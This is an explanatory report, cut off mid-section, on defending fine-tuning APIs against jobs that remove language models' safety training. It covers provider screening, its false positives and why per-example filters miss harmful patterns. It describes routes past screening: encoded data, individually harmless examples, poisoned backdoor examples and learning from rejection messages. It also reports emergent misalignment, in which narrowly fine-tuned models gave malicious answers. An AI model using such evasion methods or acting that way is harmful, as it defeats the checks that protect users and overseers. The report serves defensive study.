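# Defending fine-tuning APIs: harmful training data and the costs to attacker and defender

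## What is a fine-tuning API, and why does it need defending?

A fine-tuning API is an online service that lets customers further train a company's language model on their own examples. The company (the provider) runs the training on its own machines, keeps the new model there and lets the customer query it over the internet. An insurer might fine-tune a model to summarize claims in a fixed format, or a software firm might fine-tune one to answer in the tone of its help desk. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered some form of customization or had announced plans to.

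A fine-tuning API needs defending because customers can use it to undo a model's safety training. Providers train their models to refuse requests for malware or help with building a bomb, and a customer with the right data can train those refusals away. The provider then hosts a model that it would never have released itself. It could prevent this by closing the service. To keep the service open, it has to tell harmful jobs from ordinary ones, or limit the damage harmful jobs do, without overburdening itself or its honest customers.

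### Weights, safety training and fine-tuning

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine what it computes. The same weights hold grammar, facts about chemistry and the tendency to refuse certain requests, so training on a customer's data can change the refusals too.

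Developers first set a model's weights by pretraining it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) names two typical methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers human raters prefer, and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

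Supervised fine-tuning, the standard service, continues the training on example pairs. Each example has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message $u_i$ and the reply $a_i$ that the customer wants. With $\theta$ for the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them, training on $m$ examples looks for

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

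This sum is called the loss. If the model gives the wanted reply a probability of 1%, that example adds about 4.6 to the loss, and at 50% it adds about 0.7. The training program takes the examples in small batches and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch. The formula has no term for safety, so refusals survive only to the extent that lowering the loss doesn't disturb them.

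Changing every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many fine-tuning jobs use low-rank updates. A block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the block and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by $r$ and one of $r$ by 4,096. With $r = 16$, training adjusts 131,072 numbers, equal to 0.8% of the block's size. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, note that training less than 1% of a model's weights typically brings large gains on the customer's task. Training that small a share is also enough to remove the model's refusals.

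OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes reinforcement fine-tuning as replacing the fixed replies with a grader, a program that scores several sampled answers to each prompt. Training then shifts the model's weights towards the answers that score highly. The dataset contains prompts and may include a reference answer for each, as in Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*, and the grader determines part of what the model learns.

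### One job, from upload to a model the customer can query

OpenAI's developer documentation describes the stages of a fine-tuning job. The right-hand column below adds what a provider can do at each stage, whether or not a given provider does it.

| Stage | What the customer does | What the provider sees and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Sends a file of at least ten example conversations | Every example, and the account that sent it |
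| Job creation | Picks a base model, a file, a training method and settings such as the number of epochs | Which models and settings are on offer, and whether the data goes any further |
| Training | Waits minutes or hours | The training algorithm, the loss and the weights at every step |
| Release | Receives the new model's ID | The finished model, before the customer can touch it |
| Use | Sends prompts to that ID | Every prompt and every answer, and the power to switch the model off |

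At least for reinforcement jobs, OpenAI begins automated screening of the data when the customer starts the job, so it doesn't screen uploads that nobody trains on. OpenAI also saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three, so one job can leave the customer with three models to query.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of a fine-tuning job on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Training started at 14:03 and produced the new model at 14:45. OpenAI then spent thirteen minutes testing the model against its usage policies before enabling it. The team paid $17.42 to train on one dataset of 14,624 examples and $37.95 to train on another with the same number of longer examples. Partway through their safety tests, OpenAI emailed them to say it had flagged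 their account for generating political campaign material (the last row of the table), almost certainly because ten of their test questions asked for such material.

If the provider instead delivered the finished weights as a file, it would still have seen the dataset, but it would lose everything in the table's last row: it could not see the prompts, filter the answers or withdraw the model. The customer could also train the model further on data that the provider never sees. If the provider handed over the original weights, it would lose every row. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point likewise notes that the developer of a closed model can update it, restrict it, withdraw it and see who uses it for what, while nobody can recall an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Building resistance into the weights does not yet make up for that loss of control. According to the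 UK's AI Security Institute, the current methods can be undone in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

Stanford HAI used this to argue that a fine-tuning API brings a closed model's risk closer to an open model's. That seems right for a provider that trains on any data it receives and does no checks afterward. The table lists the places where a provider can do better, though an attacker who finds all of them well guarded may turn to an open-weight model instead.

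OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot create new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already trained stay available until OpenAI retires their base models, so they will still need monitoring after the training service ends.

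### Ten examples and twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues made the problem widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, had GPT-4 grade each model's answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and counted the share that got a 5. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo started at 1.8%. The team fine-tuned it through OpenAI's API for five epochs on ten openly harmful requests with harmful replies, which cost less than $0.20, and the share rose to 88.8%. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat went from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with fifty.

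None of the training examples appeared in the test, and ten examples are far too few to teach a model about malware, fraud and each of the other categories. More likely, as Stanford HAI also suggests, fine-tuning removed a general restraint on things the model could already do. As far as the team could tell, OpenAI's checks at the time flagged nothing. Another ten examples, with no explicitly harmful content, passed every moderation tool the team tried and still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3%.

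Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, which are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful replies. One epoch on Alpaca raised the model's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one epoch on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The damage was much smaller than from training on deliberately harmful data, but a customer who only wanted a more helpful assistant would have had no warning of it.

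The service these figures describe has since changed. The team reported its results to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### What happened with newer models

For some time, deliberate fine-tuning continued to remove refusals from stronger models. Fraser and colleagues report that Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's protections in 2024 with 340 examples. They also report that Lermen and Rogers-Smith used low-rank updates on Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion weights, which went from refusing every unsafe instruction to refusing about 1%.

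The accidental effect has turned out to be much less consistent. Fraser and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and on Dolly, repeating each run with five random seeds. Harmful compliance rose substantially every time. But when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same datasets through OpenAI's API, it became safer on average. They took this as a sign that OpenAI had added protections somewhere in the process, though they could not tell where from the outside. On the few hateful requests that the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini did fulfil, however, it sometimes produced abuse that they never saw from the original model.

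How much benign fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends heavily on the dataset. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca, depending on the random seed, and with about as many after Dolly. It complied with only 0.3% in all three runs after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and with 1.4% after one run on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Yet *RefusalGuard* (2026) gives attack success rates of 33% to 38% for the same model after MedQA training. The two studies probably differ in their test questions and training settings, and the wide gap is a reason not to rely much on either figure alone. On the safety scale of *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B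 also did worse than the original, scoring 4.50 against 5.60. The drop was no smaller for the 32-billion-weight version, which scored 4.85 against 6.40.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues questioned how the safety lost in fine-tuning is measured. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested the results with 1,840 unsafe questions from several benchmarks. Safety mostly fell in the first epoch or two and then recovered, and by the end both 8-billion-parameter models were roughly as safe as when they started. Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K scored as safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Some of the apparent damage came from errors by the automated judge. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter also answered dangerous requests with single letters, and the judge marked many of those letters as unsafe.

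Harmless data can weaken refusals in current models, sometimes badly, and nobody can yet predict how badly. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* collects several proposed reasons, including that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of a reply, and that a fine-tuned model slides back towards its pretraining, which involved far more data. To separate the effect of the training content from that of the procedure, Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, and most of the damage disappeared. A fine-tuned model also still seems to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even when it has stopped acting on the difference. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, still told the two apart almost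 perfectly after Alpaca training.

### Whose harm is it?

A customer who wants a harmful model may write the dataset, choose the settings and test the result. If the attempt fails, they can try again with a different dataset and perhaps a different account. A customer who learns how the defence works and changes the attempt to get around it is an adaptive attacker, and most of what follows concerns defences against such attackers.

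A customer may also weaken a model's safety by accident, as the Alpaca results show. This customer would usually welcome a warning or a repaired model. But these accidents make deliberate attacks harder to detect. If a job submitted in good faith can remove a third of a model's refusals, a drop in refusals is poor evidence of bad intent, and a provider that rejects every job with such a drop will turn away customers who did nothing wrong.

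The customer may also be the victim, when someone else slips bad examples into data that an honest customer collects and uploads. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish this kind of access from that of an attacker who uses the fine-tuning interface directly. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in the input, and then does what the attacker chose. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, this takes a few hundred malicious documents. The provider and the customer are on the same side here, and the customer can at least say where the data came from.

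### How to read a detection figure

Most of the defences produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. For example, a provider might receive 10 harmful jobs and 1,000 harmless ones, and use a scanner that scores each job from 0 to 1. If the scanner flags 9 of the harmful jobs and 100 of the harmless ones at a threshold of 0.5, its detection rate is 9 out of 10, or 90%, and its false positive rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. At a threshold of 0.8, it might flag 6 harmful jobs and 10 harmless ones, for a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%.

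Neither threshold is correct in itself. At 0.5, the provider's staff have 109 alarms to investigate, 100 of which concern honest customers. At 0.8, they have only 16, but the provider releases four harmful models. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, since a scanner that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Readers need to know the threshold just as much. When Qi and colleagues ran Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, on 100 harmful training replies with a threshold of 0.7, it flagged 17. A lower threshold might have caught more, at the risk of flagging more harmless text.

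## How do providers screen training data and test the resulting model?

OpenAI and Microsoft have both published fairly detailed accounts of how they check fine-tuning jobs. Before training, they screen the customer's data and refuse to train on a file with too much harmful material. After training, they ask the new model test questions and withhold it if too many of its answers are harmful. This kind of data screening usually relies on a moderation classifier, a model that scores text for categories of harm such as violence or self-harm.

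### From the score of one text to a verdict on a file

A moderation classifier is usually a language model with a different last layer. Instead of predicting the next token, that layer produces one number $z_c$ for each harm category $c$ and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_c}}$$

For example, a $z_c$ of −2 gives a score of 0.12, and a $z_c$ of 3 gives 0.95. Developers set the classifier's weights by training it on texts already labeled by category. Each category has its own score, so a racist threat can score highly for both hate and violence.

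Each category also needs its own threshold. OpenAI's public moderation tool comes with the thresholds already set. It returns a yes or no for each category and an overall yes or no called "flagged", as a customer's script shows in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, an August 2025 post on OpenAI's developer forum. Developers can also read the underlying scores.

A training file may contain thousands of examples, so the provider also needs a rule for combining the verdicts on individual examples into one verdict on the file. Suppose the threshold for violence is 0.5 and the provider tolerates ten flagged examples per file. A file with 12 examples that score 0.6 would fail, while a file with 300 examples that score 0.4 would pass because none of them crosses the threshold. If the provider added up the scores instead, the first file would get 7.2 and the second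 120, so the second would look far worse. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gives the exact rule it uses.

A classifier can also grade how severe a text is, which is different from how likely it is to belong to a category. For example, a line from a crime drama may be clearly violent but mild. Microsoft grades severity in its general service for testing AI applications. One GPT-4o model sends adversarial prompts to the customer's application, and a second labels the results as very low, low, medium or high risk.

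*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) groups data filters, tests of the finished model and moderation during use as "point-wise" detection. With these methods, the provider judges each example or conversation separately, so a dataset of examples that each look innocent can get through.

### OpenAI's data screen and its 13 tests

Once a file has passed OpenAI's data screen, the customer can use it in later jobs without another wait. For reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI screens the customer's test data as well as the training data.

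If the file fails screening, the customer gets a message saying that it either "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or attempts to create model outputs that would violate them. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a forum post by a customer who was trying to train GPT-4.1 mini, reproduces the message. The wording implies that a file can pass with a few violating examples, and that it could fail with none if OpenAI concludes that the resulting model would break its rules. The message doesn't state how many violating examples are allowed, what category of violation was found or which lines of the file caused the failure.

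According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the company scans images before training and excludes any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to tell humans from bots). This is milder than rejecting the whole fine-tuning job.

Once training ends, OpenAI tests the new model's behavior in 13 safety categories, which OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists:

- sexual content, and separately sexual content involving minors
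- violence
- hate, hate with threats, and harassment with threats
- instructions for self-harm, and statements of intent to self-harm
- illicit acts, with "how to shoplift" as the example
- propaganda, and advice that violates OpenAI's policies
- sensitive data, and highly sensitive data

Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many test examples fail in one category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment, even if it passes the other twelve. For example, OpenAI could block a model trained on crude jokes because it failed only the harassment category. OpenAI doesn't say what the thresholds are or how many test examples it uses.

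At this stage the customer does learn which categories the model failed, from a message in the job's record. OpenAI suggests adding training examples for those categories, guided by its Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and training again. This advice is useful to someone whose harmless data has weakened the model's refusals, but an attacker can also use the message to learn where the last attempt fell short.

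The test is named "refusals_v3" in OpenAI's error messages, which show that it runs category by category. The name suggests that it measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Such a test would have caught the models in Qi and colleagues' experiments, which answered most harmful requests. But a model can refuse every test question and still misbehave in situations the test doesn't cover.

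When a customer pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job, OpenAI saves the current model and runs its normal safety screening before anyone can use it, so a customer can't avoid the test by stopping early.

### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and runs its own checks there. Microsoft says these are partly meant to stop bad actors from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the procedure for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.

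Before training, Microsoft checks the data for four types of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set level of severity, the training job fails. Microsoft then sends the customer a list of the types of harm, asks them to fix the data and try again, and doesn't charge for the job.

After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the new model, using the same approach as in its tests of base models, and checks the answers for the same four types of harm. If harmful content turns up at more than "an acceptable rate", the customer cannot deploy the model and again receives a message listing the types of harm. Microsoft waives the charge for the training run here too, even though it has already used the computing time.

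Customers can't change the thresholds for either check. Azure lets some customers adjust the content filters on a deployed model, but those settings don't affect the fine-tuning checks. Microsoft runs the evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, keeps no copy of the training data for this purpose, and stores only whether the model was judged deployable. This helps confidentiality but probably leaves less to review if a customer disputes the result.

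Microsoft's description lists four types of harm (violence, sex, hate and self-harm) and has no equivalent of OpenAI's category for illicit acts. Help with fraud or malware, both of which Qi and colleagues tested for, need not contain any of the four. Microsoft may have other ways of catching fine-tuning jobs that teach a model to give such help, but its two published checks don't obviously cover them.

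Microsoft's checks will matter more as OpenAI winds down its own fine-tuning service. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists the GPT-4.1 models, the reasoning model o4-mini and, in a private preview, GPT-5. Microsoft also offers fine-tuning for several open-weight models, including a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Customers can pause a job only if it uses an OpenAI model, and Microsoft makes the partly trained model available only after safety evaluations. Microsoft's description of its two checks also names only OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how far Microsoft tests the others.

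### Amazon, Mistral and Google

Amazon's Bedrock service fine-tunes models from several companies, and it checks jobs on Anthropic's models against Anthropic's rules. A customer may get an error saying that automated tests flagged the job for material "potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's third-party license terms". AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* tells the customer to make sure the dataset follows Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the error persists. The error includes no category, so the customer learns even less than one rejected by Microsoft. In November 2025, *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning*, part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's review of AI companies, listed one Anthropic model as open to fine-tuning through Bedrock, Claude 3 Haiku, which was already old and small.

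Mistral, the French developer, has marked its fine-tuning service as deprecated. A job's status had to change from "QUEUED" to "VALIDATED" before training could start. Mistral's *Text & Vision Fine-tuning* describes this validation as a check of file format and doesn't mention a check for harmful content, though Mistral may have run one without documenting it.

Google also fine-tunes Gemini models for its cloud customers, but its checks don't seem to be publicly documented in as much detail as OpenAI's or Microsoft's.

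### Files that passed the public tool and failed anyway

Customers have posted complaints for years that these checks reject harmless work. The posts show what kinds of trouble customers run into, but they can't be used to estimate a false positive rate, because people whose jobs went through have little reason to post, hardly anyone shares the full dataset, and some of the rejected files may well have broken the rules.

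Many customers checked their training data with OpenAI's public moderation tool, found little or nothing flagged, and still had the file rejected. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a long forum thread that began with GPT-4o mini, one customer removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the tool had flagged, and OpenAI still refused the rest. Another customer in the thread found that no example scored above 0.12 in any category. A customer in *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* removed every example flagged in any category, leaving 6% of the originals, and OpenAI refused those too.

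Some of these figures may be unreliable. The customer who posted *Fine-tuning blocked* reported checking the data at a threshold of 0.001, far stricter than the examples above, and finding nothing. An Azure customer, Cohen (2024), also mentioned 0.001 in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, and published the script. The script sets that threshold but never uses it, relying instead on the tool's own yes-or-no results. It therefore showed only that Cohen's file was clean by the tool's default standard. Other customers could easily have made the same mistake.

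Even so, this complaint is more convincing than most, because it doesn't depend on whether the rejections were right. If OpenAI screened training files with the same classifier and thresholds as its public tool, a file with no examples flagged by the tool couldn't have too many flagged examples. So either OpenAI screens training files differently, or it rejected these ones because of what the model would learn. One customer in the GPT-4o mini thread had trained successfully on some examples that the public tool had flagged, so the fine-tuning screen isn't simply a stricter version of the tool. Yet OpenAI's support staff had recommended the tool for checking files in advance.

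In Cohen's case, the customer used OpenAI's tool to filter data that included dialogue from films and television, then submitted it to Microsoft, which rejected it for violence. The simpler explanation here is that Microsoft screens data with its own tool.

### The same data, with different results

Other customers saw the same data pass once and fail later. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses, and the model had passed OpenAI's safety tests. When the customer repeated the job with the same dataset, random seed and settings, the new model failed. A reply in the thread said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. This suggests that a fault or a change on OpenAI's side caused the failure.

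*Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* describes two jobs that a customer started at the same time with the same training and validation data. The standing instructions had the role "system" in one job and "developer" in the other. One job finished, and OpenAI blocked the other for its data. The label should not affect whether a text is harmful, so at least one of the verdicts was probably wrong.

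Tests of the finished model are inevitably somewhat inconsistent, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose a provider asks 100 questions in a category and allows five harmful answers. A model that answers harmfully 4% of the time should pass but will fail about 21% of the time by chance, while one with a rate of 8% should fail but will pass about 18% of the time. Wrongly passing a model is the more serious error, since an attacker can resubmit a job that fails. Asking more questions would make both errors rarer but raise the cost of every job. Fraser and colleagues set out to study ways of protecting fine-tuned models, but because of this problem they first examined 150 model checkpoints to see whether safety measurements were repeatable.

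Sometimes the safety evaluation fails to run properly. *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* includes the log of a job that OpenAI created at 15:31. The job validated its files in seven seconds and finished training at 16:18. The safety evaluation then stopped with an internal error three times, and the job failed. Customers in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* reported similar errors in the tests for hate, illicit acts and sexual content, though one customer's training data was unrelated to any of these topics. Withholding an untested model is the cautious choice, but to the customer it looks much the same as a rejection.

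### Customers who need harmful text

A company building a threat detector has to train it on examples of threats, which a provider's screening may reject. Ayala (2025) described such a case in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*. Ayala's organization was building a classifier and already had Microsoft's approval to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but Microsoft rejected the training data with the message "violence (70)", apparently a count of the offending examples. Ayala replied that the organization couldn't remove them because the classifier needed them, and asked whether the approval could extend to training. Microsoft's published rules do not extend that approval to training.

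An academic studying how well language models classify political discourse started the GPT-4o mini thread. The examples contained crude language and political argument, but OpenAI had accepted the same task for GPT-3.5. Support recommended removing the problematic examples, which would have made the results no longer comparable with the earlier ones. The academic then tried a public research dataset of tweets from 2018, and OpenAI refused that as well. Another customer in the thread had the same trouble with election campaign emails.

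A dataset for training an abuse classifier has abuse in the user's messages and labels such as "threat" in the replies, whereas a dataset meant to produce an abusive model has abuse in the replies. Since the training loss usually counts only the replies, a provider could score them separately and be more lenient about the messages. It couldn't ignore the messages, because they determine when the model gives each reply. It isn't public whether OpenAI or Microsoft already scores the two separately, but Ayala's case suggests that Microsoft didn't in early 2025, or didn't do so enough to help.

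Screening can also reject ordinary images. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, Lin (2025) reported that Azure had begun rejecting their images for containing CAPTCHAs, and asked Microsoft whether the detection threshold had changed that month. A Microsoft moderator answered that OpenAI had probably made its detection stricter.

### What a rejected customer can do

Customers complain about the lack of explanation nearly as much as about the rejections. A customer in *Fine tuning is almost impossible* wanted to know which line was at fault, after finding scores as low as 0.000064 with the public tool. Without that information, several customers submitted parts of their data to see which OpenAI would accept. Some wrote to OpenAI for help. One was still waiting after almost three weeks, and another after a month.

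Providers have a reason to be vague about why they reject training data. If OpenAI identified every offending line, an attacker could edit those lines and try again. But vagueness only slows down such an attacker, who can still learn from repeated rejections, and it leaves honest customers unable to fix real problems in their data. Microsoft compromises by listing the types of harm. A provider could also give line numbers only to customers whose identity and purpose it has verified.

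A rejection may cost less money than customers fear. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 was furious that a job had failed for "harassment". The dataset taught the model a specialized programming language and, according to the customer, contained no negative words. OpenAI's automated support explained that the company had never charged for the job, because it had failed. But the customer had lost the model and had already spent a week trying to train a replacement while OpenAI's system showed the files as validating.

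### The published checks compared

| Provider | What it checks | When | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Text examples, against its usage policies | After the customer starts the job, before training | The job fails, with a general message and no line numbers |
| OpenAI | Images, for people, faces, children and CAPTCHAs | Before training | OpenAI leaves out the image and trains on the rest |
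| OpenAI | The finished model, in 13 safety categories | After training, before release | OpenAI blocks the model and lists the failed categories |
| Microsoft | Training data, for four types of harm and their severity | Before training | The job fails without charge, and the customer learns the types of harm |
| Microsoft | The finished model, for the same four types of harm | After training, before deployment | The customer can't deploy the model, learns the types of harm and pays nothing for the training |
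| Amazon, for Anthropic's models | Fine-tuning materials, against Anthropic's license terms | Not stated | The customer gets an error and should review the data or contact support |
| Mistral (deprecated) | File format; no content check described | Before training | Not stated |

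## Why can a harmful dataset pass when each example looks harmless?

Pointwise screening judges each training example separately. It can catch a file of bomb recipes, because each recipe is harmful by itself, but it fails when the harm lies in a pattern across many examples. No single example contains the pattern, so even the best rule can't detect it by judging examples one at a time.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute got fine-tuned OpenAI models to answer prohibited questions, even though every training example and every later conversation was harmless when judged alone (*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, 2025).

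### One toss and 265 tosses

Suppose an inspector has to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, but sees only one toss. Heads is an ordinary result for either coin. The best the inspector can do is call the coin biased whenever it lands heads, which gives a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 50%, because a single toss contains no other information. An inspector who sees a thousand tosses but judges each one separately has the same detection and false positive rates on every toss.

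An inspector who can count does much better. In $n$ tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For the biased coin it varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}/\sqrt{n}$, or about $0.49/\sqrt{n}$. The inspector needs a threshold between the two. About 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, and another 5% lies that far below. So, for an error rate of 5% each way, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5 and also 1.645 below 0.6:

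$$0.5 + 1.645\cdot\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \;=\; 0.6 - 1.645\cdot\frac{0.49}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This gives $\sqrt{n} = 1.645 \times 0.99 / 0.1 \approx 16.3$, so $n$ is about 265. The inspector should call the coin biased if at least 146 of the 265 tosses are heads.

A weaker bias takes many more tosses to detect. For a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, the same calculation gives about 27,000. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) treats it as well known that the number of tosses needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the bias, so halving the bias quadruples the number.

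The inspector needs to store only two running totals. The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) covers harder problems, in which an inspector can store only a fixed number of bits and needs more samples when it has less memory.

OpenAI's data screen does combine results across examples to a limited extent, because it rejects files with "too many" violating examples. But the count is useful only if the classifier flags the right thing. A violence classifier would score both heads and tails at about zero, so it would find no violations to count, even across 265 examples.

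### Which coin should the inspector test?

Unlike the inspector above, a provider checking a customer's file usually doesn't know what to count. The feature that marks the dataset as harmful could be the length of the replies, their tone, the mix of topics or some combination of these.

Suppose there are 100 features, each like a separate coin. If the inspector tests each at a 5% false positive rate and all 100 are fair, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. To bring the overall rate back to about 5%, the inspector has to test each feature at a 0.05% false positive rate. That moves the threshold from 1.645 to 3.29 standard deviations above 0.5, and the number of tosses needed rises from 265 to about 600. With a million features, it is still only about 1,200.

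So the inspector can check a long list of suspects, provided that the inspector can write the list. That soon becomes impossible when features combine, because a hundred yes-or-no features can combine in about $10^{30}$ ways, far too many for any computer to test one by one. Looking for any irregularity, without a list, also takes more data. According to *$\ell_p$ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014), the number of rolls needed to tell whether a die with $k$ sides is fair grows with $\sqrt{k}/\epsilon^2$. A die with 10,000 sides therefore needs roughly 70 times as many rolls as a coin, and a typical question has far more than 10,000 possible replies.

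A bigger difficulty, I'd argue on behalf of any provider, is that it has no fair coin to compare with.

Customers upload data because they want the model to behave unusually. An insurer's file, for example, has skewed vocabulary, length and format. A test for departures from ordinary text would therefore flag nearly every legitimate job. The provider has to know which skews are harmful, and it can't tell that from counts alone.

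### What else a text filter misses

A filter can't detect harmful content in text it can't decode. Davies and colleagues describe how Halawi and colleagues got harmful material past a provider's checks in 2024 by encoding it, though encoded text at least looks odd.

A few bad examples can also get lost among thousands of good ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on a mathematics dataset with 100 planted examples and 5,040 harmless ones. The detectors were set to flag the most unusual 2% of examples. Most filter configurations found none of the planted examples. Flagging 2% at random would have caught two on average, so the planted examples probably looked no more unusual than the rest.

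Adding clean data doesn't reliably weaken the effect of bad data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that when GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, a backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of bad examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. Providers therefore have reason to limit the number of violating examples as well as their share. A limit of 1% allows 10 in a file of 1,000 but 1,000 in a file of 100,000. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) also reports cases where bad examples that had failed to create a backdoor alone succeeded as part of a larger, mostly clean file.

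Backdoors cause trouble after training too, because a provider that doesn't know the trigger may test the finished model and find nothing wrong.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, notes from an MIT lecture, Syla and Li (2026) suggest that training moved the model in a generally malicious direction instead of teaching it only to write insecure code.

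In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on cartoonishly wrong ones.

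Wrong advice about brakes contains no hate, sex or threats, so a moderation classifier has little to detect. Wang and colleagues warn that data like this, sent through a fine-tuning API, might get past safeguards. The weakness is in what the filter looks for and has little to do with whether it remembers other examples, since a good mechanic could find the error in each example without seeing the rest. A provider could therefore screen for correctness one example at a time, if it could afford enough expertise and was willing to annoy customers whose data contains careless mistakes.

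Such a screen might not need to catch every bad example. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in files of 6,000, misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But a signal in the model that is associated with toxic characters rose at just 5%, so shares below those levels may still do harm.

When every example in a file is wrong, rejecting the file works much better than deleting the examples that the provider's checker flags. Suppose the checker finds 80% of errors. Deleting them from a file that is half wrong reduces the wrong share to about 17%, but if the file is entirely wrong, everything left is still wrong.

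Testing the finished model helps, but a short test could miss the damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the damage as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict this pattern from the original model's activations, which might help a provider choose test questions.

### Subliminal learning

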